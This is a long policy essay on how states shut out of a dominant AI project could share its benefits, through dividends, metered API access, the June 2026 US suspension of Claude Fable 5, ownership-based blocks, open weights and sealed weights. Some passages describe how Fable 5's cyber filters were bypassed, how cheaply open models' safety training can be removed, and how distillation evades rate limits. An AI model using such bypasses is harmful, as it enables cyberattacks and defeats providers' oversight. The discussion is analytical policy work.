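Governments could tax the profits instead, which O'Keefe and colleagues accept might be better overall, but this is not yet realistic for most excluded states. Human Rights Watch's *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights* (2026) explains that many tax treaties let a country tax a company's profits only if the company has a physical presence there. A project that served the whole world from data centres in a few countries would owe very little tax in the others.

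### Dividends that stop at the border

In 2026 several politicians and companies proposed sharing AI wealth, mostly with citizens of their own countries. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to place half the stock of the largest American AI companies in a public fund. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000. Divided among everyone in the world, the same money would come to a little over $40 each. Windfall Trust's *Brief #12* points out that such a fund helps only American citizens, who are a small part of humanity.

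Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has reportedly suggested a smaller version, in which leading AI companies would each give 5% of their equity to American sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). A joint project would not necessarily be more generous to outsiders. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes an international AI project, under a treaty, whose benefits would be distributed among participating member states.

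South Korea's plans show how a country with strong industry might use AI money. Bloomberg Law's *Korea Roils Market by Floating ‘Citizen Dividend’ From AI* (2026) reports that in May the presidential policy chief suggested paying citizens a dividend from taxes on AI profits, and the main share index fell by as much as 5.1% before he clarified that he meant only excess tax revenue. *South Korea plans future fund fueled by chip boom* (Connor, 2026) describes a broader plan by July for a fund that would support housing and jobs for young people and invest in semiconductors, robotics and AI data centres. Money could buy capability there because South Korea already had chipmakers to invest in and could still buy what it lacked.

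Equity also ties its owners to the project's profits. Windfall Trust warns that a government with shares in AI companies has an incentive to protect their earnings, and that the shares will return less than hoped if suppliers or users get most of the gains. But an excluded state would have little reason to welcome high prices. If the project raised its prices and earned an extra $100 billion, a state of fifty million people paying in proportion to its population would pay about $600 million of that and get back less than $60 million under Forethought's terms.

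### What free goods do to local producers

Free outputs can harm the people who used to make the same things. If the project translates every document and writes every program for free, local translators and software firms lose customers, and students stop training for those jobs. The state then becomes less able to do this work itself if the service ends. Paid services also send income abroad. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) shows that when part of the income from AI flows abroad, an economy behind the frontier has less total disposable income, even if the gap between its own rich and poor narrows.

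Economists have argued over the same effect in food aid for decades. The worry is that free grain lowers the local price, so farmers plant less and the country needs more aid the next year. In Ethiopia, shipments lowered prices for producers and consumers the following year. Shipments below a tenth of domestic production appeared harmless, but larger ones showed signs of disrupting local markets.

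But lower prices don't always mean smaller harvests. Lavy (1990), in *Does food aid depress food production?*, found that food aid in sub-Saharan Africa raised food production overall, and that its benefits were most likely to outweigh the harm when the donated food differed from local crops. Donors also send food to places where harvests have failed, which can make aid look like the cause of low production. After allowing for this, Abdulai, Barrett and Hoddinott (2005), in *Does food aid really have disincentive effects?*, found no support for the claim that aid discourages production, and some signs that aid increased it in the short term. The risk to local production is greatest when aid arrives at the wrong time, misses the hungriest people or enters a market poorly connected to others.

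Lavy's result is encouraging for medicines that no local company could have invented, but less so for translation, routine programming or reading scans, which local people already do. Quantity is a bigger worry. Donors ration grain because it is expensive to ship, but a project with enough computing power could meet a country's entire demand for software, which would be far more than a tenth of local production. The damage might also last longer, because a farmer who plants less this year still knows how to farm, while a country that trains no radiologists for ten years will find it hard to replace those it loses.

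Money would let the state buy from its own producers, which is why some economists preferred financial aid to food aid. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think technology often helps people in need more than development aid does, because aid comes with conditions and distortions. They point to telephones, which have helped poor countries in education, public health and emergencies. A project could avoid part of the trade-off by giving away a drug formula and paying factories in the recipient's region to make the pills.

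### Goods now or capability later

The poorest countries may benefit more from finished goods than from a capability they cannot use. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report that one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day and that two billion people have no internet access. The government of a very poor country would get little from model weights without the electricity, chips and engineers to run them, and its patients need medicines this year.

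The goods would have to suit the excluded states, however. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that developers may design technology badly for the groups that could benefit most, or fail to supply it to them. It suggests an international body that would obtain or develop AI systems for these groups and work with local businesses and governments to learn what they need. Philanthropists already fund some of this work. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B*, reports that the foundation will spend the $1 billion over two years on health, education, advice for small farmers and training models on local languages. The language work would also give local developers data for their own use, if the foundation let them keep it.

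The argument from urgent need weakens as countries grow richer. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that a claim to technology based on human rights seems to no longer apply once people's basic needs are met. The state of fifty million, with its universities and public health service, has already met many of those needs, so it would have more to lose if it gave up its own AI research in exchange for free goods. A very poor state with no such research can accept the medicines without giving up a fallback, as long as it does not also promise never to develop its own AI research.

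## Metered access to a model, and how it can be cut off

Metered access gives a state more freedom than finished goods do, because its own doctors, analysts and companies decide what to ask the model. But the provider can refuse any request at any time, and a government with authority over the provider can order it to refuse, as the United States did in June 2026.

### What the provider controls

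When a hospital's software sends a question to a hosted model, it attaches a key that identifies the hospital's account. The provider's computers check that the account is valid and within its allowance, and a filter checks the question for signs of danger. The model then writes an answer, which the provider may also filter before returning it. The provider records the exchange and bills the hospital for it. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. If the provider closes the account, the hospital keeps only the answers it already has.

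The provider can also make the service worse without closing any account. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, used several of these controls on Claude Fable 5, the model at the centre of the June episode. Its filters are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a request that narrowly got past them would probably still produce nothing dangerous. When a filter blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A national cyber-defence agency, whose daily tasks closely resemble an attacker's, might formally have access to the newest model but get the older one for much of its work.

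Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for thirty days. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this caused real problems with customers, though it helped the company study and stop misuse. A health ministry using a model on these terms would have to accept a foreign company holding a month of its queries.

The provider can change the price and quantity of access just as easily. In the first week of July, subscribers on most paid plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after that they had to buy credits. A tight enough limit would partly cut off a state. If 100,000 doctors each ask 50 questions a day, they need five million answers, so a daily limit of one million would leave four out of five questions unanswered.

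The provider also decides which version its customers get, and many don't know which one they are using. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that a company's sales platform or coding tools may send requests to a model that no one chose, especially if they adopt the latest version automatically. A ministry that never signed a contract with the provider could still lose a service if a local firm built the ministry's software on the provider's model.

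### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model: Fable 5, which had strong filters, to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small number of organisations that would use it to find and repair software flaws. Three days later the Commerce Department told the company by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

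The stated concern was a way around Fable 5's filters. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic disputed that this justified withdrawing a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It found in tests that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese predecessor of Kimi K3, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. It also argued that no developer can yet prevent every bypass, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

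Anthropic had an obvious interest in these conclusions. The government's case is harder to assess because Commerce did not publish its evidence or its letter, though the letter became public through Bloomberg on 16 June. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* notes that nobody outside government knew why Commerce had singled out Anthropic, and that some observers suspected a link to the company's separate dispute with the Pentagon. If they were right, users worldwide lost access because of a dispute that did not involve them.

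The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that one of the rules Commerce relied on concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, whereas the licence requirement covered every foreign person in the world. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on a remote computer is not an export, and a bill before Congress would give it the power it now assumed it had. One possible defence is that giving users access might amount to handing over the technology, since they can copy some of a model's ability through distillation. The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt the version of a program that a computer runs, even though experts can, with great effort, reconstruct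 the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, however, thought the government's authority plausible.

No court ruled on the order. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that the customer dropped the case once access returned. A foreign government that plans to rely on an American model therefore cannot tell whether American law would protect it from a similar order.

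Access returned in stages, starting with American organisations. On 26 June Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners" from the order on Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored the model to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter. The filter blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and a large allocation of computing power for testing them. Foreign users had no part in these negotiations and got back a slightly more restrictive service. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again.

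The government also limited access without issuing an order. On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of customers. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that customers first had to get clearance from the government. The administration allowed a broad launch on 8 July.

### Blocks by country and by owner

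AI companies have already shut out whole countries on their own initiative. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China and other places where it did not offer its services. Chinese developers had alternatives, and several Chinese AI companies offered to help them switch.

A block based only on a request's location is easy to avoid, because a company can set up a subsidiary somewhere else. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says that firms from restricted countries were doing this. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore barred any organisation controlled by owners in an unsupported region, wherever it operates. That includes any firm more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore, the firm cannot use Claude even if all its staff and customers are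 Singaporean. Anthropic's reasons were that authoritarian governments can compel such companies to share data or help their intelligence services, and that the companies might use Claude's answers to train rival models.

A rule that bars customers based on who owns them lets the provider's foreign policy affect other countries' economies. Suppose an investor from a barred country buys most of an excluded state's largest hospital chain. The hospitals would lose the model, even though the state had done nothing to offend the provider. The government would have to choose between the investment and the AI, which it would not have to do if the provider blocked access only by location.

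### Choosing who gets Mythos

For its most dangerous models, Anthropic instead started with a short list of approved users. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, it gave about fifty organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. By June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) recalls foreign diplomats' frustration that all the first participants were American.

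Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over fifteen countries, including companies in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and an attack on the software of any of them could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by the number of people an attack could affect favours large countries and global suppliers, because even shutting down the entire power grid of a state of fifty million would affect only half that number. Anthropic did not, however, present the 100 million figure as a minimum.

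A state without access to the model would still benefit from its output if it used software that a partner had repaired with the model. But it would have to wait to repair systems that only it uses. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations to need the most advanced cyber capabilities, and it had approved around two hundred.

Even a large and friendly applicant could wait months for access. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would join Glasswing. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that ENISA was still waiting in July and got Mythos 5 only in September, three months after the first partners. The June order can explain only part of the delay, since Commerce had lifted it ten weeks before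 ENISA got access. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, and Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that ENISA could not use it.

ENISA had an alternative to Mythos because it had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Competition between two American companies made the delay in getting Mythos much less harmful, but a monopoly project would have no such competitor.

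CNBC's report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter, who said that by July the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models under Glasswing and OpenAI's similar scheme, Daybreak. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases. If CNBC's sources were right, a foreign hospital or power company that wanted early access needed approval from both the model's developer and the American government.

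### The talks on "trusted partners"

The June order came three days before the leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met at Evian in France. *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post based on diplomatic sources, reports that national representatives talked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick around the opening dinner about letting "trusted partners" use American models despite the restrictions. These partners could be countries or companies. If an allied country is the partner, its government can decide which of its hospitals and agencies get access, but if companies are the partners, Washington or the provider decides.

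Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, reports that the leaders agreed to share data and evaluations and to seek common standards for assessing models. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said he expected progress on access in the coming weeks. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, judged that the meeting had produced nothing conclusive.

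What followed was mostly an American arrangement for companies. By September, companies in a "trusted partner" programme had access to advanced models before their public release, but the administration had not explained how it chose members, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. The administration had also finalised a voluntary framework for testing new models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that it had not published the framework. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, still could not tell whether the framework stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. However, Washington had just dropped its request that developers withhold new models from Britain's testing institute, according to The Straits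 Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* reports that in November the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, but an agreement to protect supply chains does not give the partners a right to use a model. By December 2026 no G7 scheme for access to American models had become public. Allies were getting access case by case from companies that were unsure of the rules. A state with weaker ties to Washington than Germany or Japan can probably expect less access.

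### Does revocable access deepen dependence?

The June order showed that a government can cut off a hosted model within hours, even if it neither owns nor runs the model. The order alone does not show that metered access makes states more dependent. Metered access does so if it widens the gap between the project's model and whatever states would use instead, and there are several reasons to doubt that the June episode is good evidence of this.

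One is that the cutoff was so short. The state in the earlier example gets 100 units a year from access, would get 60 from its fallback, and would pay 10 to switch. During an outage it can wait without AI or switch at once.

| Length of outage | Loss if the state waits | Loss if it switches at once |
|---|---|---|
| 19 days | 5 | 12 |
| 61 days | 17 | 17 |
| 180 days | 49 | 30 |
| One year | 100 | 50 |

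Waiting was the better choice for an outage of nineteen days, with a loss of only 5 units. But on 12 June users did not know how long the outage would last, and Anthropic could say only that it was trying to restore access as soon as possible. The length depended on talks between the company and the American government, both of which wanted the models back in use. But a government that cut off a state to win a concession would have a reason to keep the outage going until the state gave in. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile, so it would be unwise to count on an outage ending after nineteen days.

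The June order probably did limited damage, because users kept Anthropic's older models. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few people can have come to rely on it, and most could go back to Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 was worth 100 units a year to a user and Opus 4.8 was worth 90, the user lost only 10 units a year. But Opus 4.8 offers a state little security, because it ran on the same company's computers under the same country's laws, and Commerce could have named it in the letter too. A state should count an older model as a fallback only if the party that might cut off the newest model cannot cut off the older one as well. Under a monopoly, the project would own every hosted model, old or new, and the state would be left with whatever weights it had already copied.

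American users lost Fable 5 as well, but only because Anthropic could not quickly tell who was foreign. Two weeks later it was able to restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations while foreign partners waited. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to work out which of their staff were foreign nationals and which models those people could use. That would make a second order easier to apply to foreigners alone. Governments hesitate to use measures that hurt their own companies, but a monopoly project that gave each government its own accounts could cut off one state without affecting anyone else.

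The objection that I would expect a foreign ministry to take most seriously concerns trust.

Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks exposed American surveillance of foreigners' internet traffic. The Obama administration responded with reforms, but the distrust lasted, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on sending data to the United States. Kerry expects the June order to do similar harm by treating allies as adversaries. RUSI thinks the order will push more countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese. A provider that expects a cutoff to drive customers away has a reason to avoid one.

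That reason is strong only while customers can leave. States that distrusted a monopoly project would still have no other supplier of the best AI. In June the loss of trust also largely hurt Anthropic, which had opposed the order, rather than the government that issued it. Microsoft has tried to reassure European customers by promising to go to court if a government ordered it to suspend its services there. Such a promise has some value, though Anthropic's objections did not keep Fable 5 running for even a day. It would have no value if a government owned the project, because the party promising to defend a state's access in court would also be the one that had cut it off.

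A state can limit its dependence by keeping its fallback ready to use. Suppose it spends 3 units a year running an open-weight model alongside the project's, so that the open model can take over immediately. In a cutoff, it would then spend 2 units on switching instead of 10, and it would avoid a three-month delay that would otherwise cost it 15. This saves 23 units per cutoff, so the precaution is worthwhile if the yearly chance of a cutoff is above about 13%.

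The precaution helps much less if the project's model improves and the fallback doesn't. If access is worth 150 units and the fallback is still worth 60, the state loses 92 units in the first year after a cutoff with the precaution and 115 without it, mostly because of the gap between the two models. The argument that revocable access deepens dependence therefore holds for a state that stops maintaining alternatives, and for any state under a monopoly that prevents alternatives from improving. It is much weaker in today's market.

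### What monitoring catches and what leaks

Metered access limits proliferation because the weights stay with a single holder, who can also withdraw the service or repair a weakness for every user at once. Anthropic's new filter reached all of Fable 5's users within three weeks of the order, but nobody can add a filter to copies that are already on other people's machines.

Hosting a model also gives the provider evidence of how it is used. RUSI cites a late-2025 case, disclosed by Anthropic, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercial model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Monitoring did not prevent the operation from starting, but because the group's requests ran on Anthropic's computers, the company could discover the operation and close the group's accounts. It could have done neither if the group had been running its own copy.

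Filters and logs work best together. If a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. But by then the provider's logs contain dozens of blocked requests from the same account. Anthropic says that when its new filter missed the reported technique, the model's answers were too vague to help an attacker.

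Withdrawing access to a model removes only the risk it adds beyond that of other available models. If Anthropic's tests were right, switching off Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers, who could have found the same flaws with models that stayed available.

Hosted access also lets users copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has repeatedly accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this through systematic querying, according to the Harvard essay. Rate limits do not reliably prevent it. If 1,000 answers are enough to pass on a valuable skill, a laboratory with 100 accounts needs only ten answers from each, which looks like ordinary use. An excluded state might want distillation to remain possible, since it could be the state's only way to build a better fallback. Limits that protected the project's lead would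 therefore also keep the state dependent.

Users can also evade regional blocks. The subsidiaries that Anthropic described in 2025 used its models from countries where it offered its services, so blocking by location did not stop them. A rule based on ownership works only if the provider can find out who the owners are. A provider could keep out more of the people it meant to exclude by requiring identity documents from every user and ownership records from every company. These checks would also let it cut off one country's citizens without interrupting access for everyone else, which Anthropic could not do in June 2026.

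## Open weights as a grant that cannot be taken back

A provider can close an account on a hosted model in minutes, but it cannot delete weights that a state has already downloaded. A state that fears a cutoff therefore has good reason to prefer published weights. How much protection they give depends on how long the state can manage with the version it has.

### What comes with the weights and what does not

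A hospital authority that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own machines, so patients' records stay in the building and nobody abroad can count or refuse its questions. It can make as many copies as it likes. Its engineers can study how the model works inside, fine-tune it (train it further) on local records or a language the developer neglected, and share the altered version. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Developers have published more than 100,000 other variants of Qwen.

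A state that downloads open weights still needs chips to run them. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to AKE Group's *China* (2026). Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights, so at one byte each the file is 2.8 terabytes, and the machines running the model need nearly all of it in fast memory to answer at a useful speed. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. A health ministry could afford that hardware but a district hospital could not.

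The new holder also cannot rebuild the model without the training code and data (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). It gets no automatic updates, so the model keeps its old weaknesses until somebody retrains or replaces it. The model also keeps its developer's slant. Webster mentions that Chinese models have some political discipline built into the weights, and a foreign ministry would have to notice this before training it out.

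### Where the argument breaks

The argument that open weights end dependence is that nobody can recall the copies, so the provider loses control of them and therefore has no leverage over the people who hold them.

Nobody disputes that the copies are beyond recall. Open weights have no undo button, as Özcan and colleagues put it.

A developer that releases its weights loses almost all control over them. It can still attach a licence and sue anyone who breaks it, but this works best against companies that do business in the developer's own country and poorly against foreign governments. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Chinese users allegedly put the models to military use.

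A provider has leverage over anyone who wants something it can withhold, and the holder of one model usually wants the next, so the conclusion about leverage is wrong. Take the state from the earlier examples, for which the model is worth 100 units a year, the only alternative is worth 60 and switching costs 10. Suppose each yearly version is worth 20 units more than the last, a monopoly keeps the alternative from improving, and the provider then stops sharing new versions.

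| Year after the provider stops | Value of the newest model | Loss if the state has a copy of the last version | Loss if it had only metered access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 20 | 70 |
| 2 | 140 | 40 | 80 |
| 3 | 160 | 60 | 100 |
| 5 | 200 | 100 | 140 |

The copy saves the state 50 units in the first year and 40 in each later year. In the first year, the state could refuse any demand that would set it back more than 20 units. But the state's losses keep growing, and by the fifth year they exceed what a state with metered access lost at the start. Releasing the weights therefore ends the provider's leverage from the released version and postpones its leverage from the successor.

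The state can use that time to improve its copy. If its engineers added 10 units a year through fine-tuning, the losses in the third column would halve. The speed of progress matters just as much. If models stopped improving, a copy of the last one would make the state independent for as long as it could get chips to run it.

### China and the next release

China is the best available test of such a grant, because its companies publish the strongest open-weight models. Cheung and Wang report that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025. For many states, the fallback is now a model whose weights a Chinese company chose to publish.

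Reports in early July 2026 suggested that Beijing might limit such releases. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on three unnamed sources, reports that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai over the previous month to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both closed and open, including unreleased ones. Officials also talked about making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. Two of the sources said the limits might apply only to future models. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes similar consultations on how to keep Western companies from buying Chinese technology and start-ups.

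On 17 July, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source and openness. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 the day before, and it uploaded the full weights ten days later. Some observers concluded that China had committed to open models. Webster thinks they overlooked Xi's next point, a call for more awareness of risk and for AI that stays secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government wants both openness and security and had not yet decided how to balance them.

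China's reasons for releasing weights could also change. Cheung and Wang attribute the policy largely to a shortage of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's compute, which put it two years behind. Publishing a model lets developers everywhere improve it and Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to it. A product director at Z.ai added that the company had to release its models openly to enter the American market, because customers there would not accept a Chinese company's API. If China had plenty of chips and more trust abroad, its companies could earn more by selling hosted access and would have less reason to give their best models away.

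Alibaba has already withheld a successor's weights once. Earlier in 2026, it offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. Webster attributes this to business strategy, since Alibaba is a large cloud provider that wants customers for its other services. Anyone who had downloaded an earlier Qwen kept it but had to accept metered access to get the best new one. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba went back to publishing the weights of its top models, while seeking a share of revenue from other companies that host them. In the meantime, users who insisted on weights could turn to DeepSeek, Z.ai or Moonshot, whereas a monopoly project's users would have had to wait.

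On 16 October the Chinese government published draft export rules. They would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports but exempt technology already in the public domain, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rules would cover large models that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, have more than 2 trillion parameters, or rank among the ten most capable in the world. Kimi K3 is above the size threshold, but the exemption should cover it because its weights are already public. A successor of the same size would need a licence because its weights would not yet be public.

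For now that licence would be easy to get. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report on the ministry's explanation, describes automatic licensing for companies that publish restricted AI technology as open source, with approval almost as soon as they file. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July, would get extra help with exports meant to build their AI abilities. The draft would ban only a narrower group of exports, including AI that writes malicious code and models trained on what China classes as "core data".

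Until the final list takes effect, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) requires companies to register before they license a listed technology for use abroad. The public comment period closed on 15 November. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, reported in October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licensing. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions about this. Z.ai's newest weights were also public that month, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

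Cheung and Wang argued in August that Beijing was moving towards tiered rules. Their best evidence was a May meeting at the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, where the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed simple filing for basic open-source technology, security assessments and export controls for frontier technology, and little or no release of anything vital to national security. The October draft has a roughly similar structure, which supports their forecast. But automatic licensing makes the middle tier very permissive, which fits Webster's expectation that officials will block releases only when the security risks outweigh the benefits and cannot be reduced in any other way. Webster adds that Beijing can wait and stop the next Chinese release if necessary, because American companies will probably meet new dangers first.

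The Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) takes the draft as a sign that Beijing wants everyone to know it can close the outflow, though it is not doing so now. That seems right, because a ministry that grants licences automatically this year can start refusing them next year. If it did, a foreign hospital already running Kimi K3 would lose nothing, but one counting on the successor would have to find another supplier. China has not yet blocked a major release in this way, so nobody knows how much foreign users would give up to get a release that was blocked.

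### What the provider gives up

Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that once somebody downloads a model, the developer loses all the controls it would have over a hosted service, including monitoring, rate limits, repairs and withdrawal. The developer can publish a safer version, but anyone who wants the unsafe one will keep their copy.

Removing the safeguards is also cheap. Toh and Jain cite one experiment that undid the safety training of a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters for less than $200 of computing, and another that needed only about a hundred examples. The model people use may therefore differ from the one the developer tested before release. Researchers have also removed safeguards from a closed model through its provider's fine-tuning service, but a provider can detect this and close the account. An attacker could get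 some use from Kimi K3 without altering it. Webster cites American and British government testers who found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, though they judged Chinese models well behind the best American ones at such attacks.

An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models adds little threat to China, because few people have enough computing power to use them against it, and the United States, which does, already has stronger models. Hardware is only a partial barrier, since users can compress a model to run on cheaper machines, and criminals can rent or steal computing time. The need for hardware also weakens the case for open weights as a form of sharing, because if most attackers lack the machines to run a model, most poor countries do too.

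A government that runs a model for its own ministries can still log their requests, set limits and block misuse, much as the provider did. Neither the government nor anyone else has this control over strangers who download the same weights.

### Weights for one state

A project that did not want to publish its weights could give them to a single government under a contract. The state would get most of the protection against a cutoff that published weights offer, since it could keep running its copy after a dispute. The project would know who held the model and could inspect the recipient's security before the transfer. But privately shared weights can quickly leak to the public, as LLaMA's did after Meta gave them to researchers.

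A contract also gives the provider's government legal powers that it would not have after a public release. The American letter of June 2026 covered re-exports and transfers within a country as well as exports, according to Mayer Brown. If a contract had similar terms, a health ministry might need foreign permission to pass its copy to a university in the same city. If it ignored the terms, it might face lawsuits, trade penalties or the loss of the next version.

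Both great powers have drafted rules that treat publication more leniently than private transfer. In January 2025, the United States issued a rule to control exports of advanced weights. It exempted open-weight models, and closed ones trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains. The US government rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect. Under the Chinese draft, a company would get an automatic licence to publish a restricted model worldwide, but would generally need an ordinary licence to install it on a foreign customer's machines. The company could also use the automatic licence to install the model on its own cloud servers in the customer's country. For the customer, this is little better than an API, because the company still controls the machines.

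The project could instead supply sealed weights. It would encrypt the model and install it in the recipient's data centre, on hardware that decrypts it only inside the chip. Officials could then use the model without anyone abroad reading their questions, but they could not copy the weights, study them or strip out the safeguards. The state's dependence on the project would vary with how long the decryption key lasted. If the hardware had to fetch a new key from the project every month, the project could end the service within a month. If the key were permanent, the state could use the model until the machines wore out, but it would need the project's help to move the model to new ones.

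| Arrangement | What the state keeps after a cutoff | What the provider can still do | Who else might get the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | A copy it can run, alter and move to new machines | Withhold the next version | Anyone |
| Copy under contract | The same, perhaps in breach of the contract | Withhold the next version, sue or impose penalties | Anyone, if the copy leaks |
| Sealed weights, permanent key | The use of the model until the machines fail | Refuse new versions and replacement machines | Nobody, unless someone breaks the seal |
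| Sealed weights, renewable key | The use of the model until the key expires | Switch the model off | Nobody, unless someone breaks the seal |

Sealing could reduce the risk a good deal. If theft and tampering accounted for half of each holder's 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, and the seal prevented both, the combined chance for twenty holders would fall from 18% to just under 10%. But the seal might not hold, because a recipient government would have the machines in its own building and years to try to open them.

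Sealed weights with a permanent key may be the best realistic offer for a state that mainly fears a sudden cutoff, because it could keep its hospitals running while it looked for an alternative. But its engineers would learn very little from a model they could not open, so the state would be no closer to building its own.

### The case for release and the proposals for tiers

Open weights let a government test a model itself instead of trusting the provider's claims. Yuyuan Tantian argues that training a top model takes tens of thousands of chips but checking it for dangers takes far fewer, so many more research groups and governments could check it if they had the weights. The account is defending Chinese policy, but its argument is good. An excluded state that planned to use the monopoly project's model in its power stations would want to look for hidden faults, and through an API it could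 study only the model's answers.

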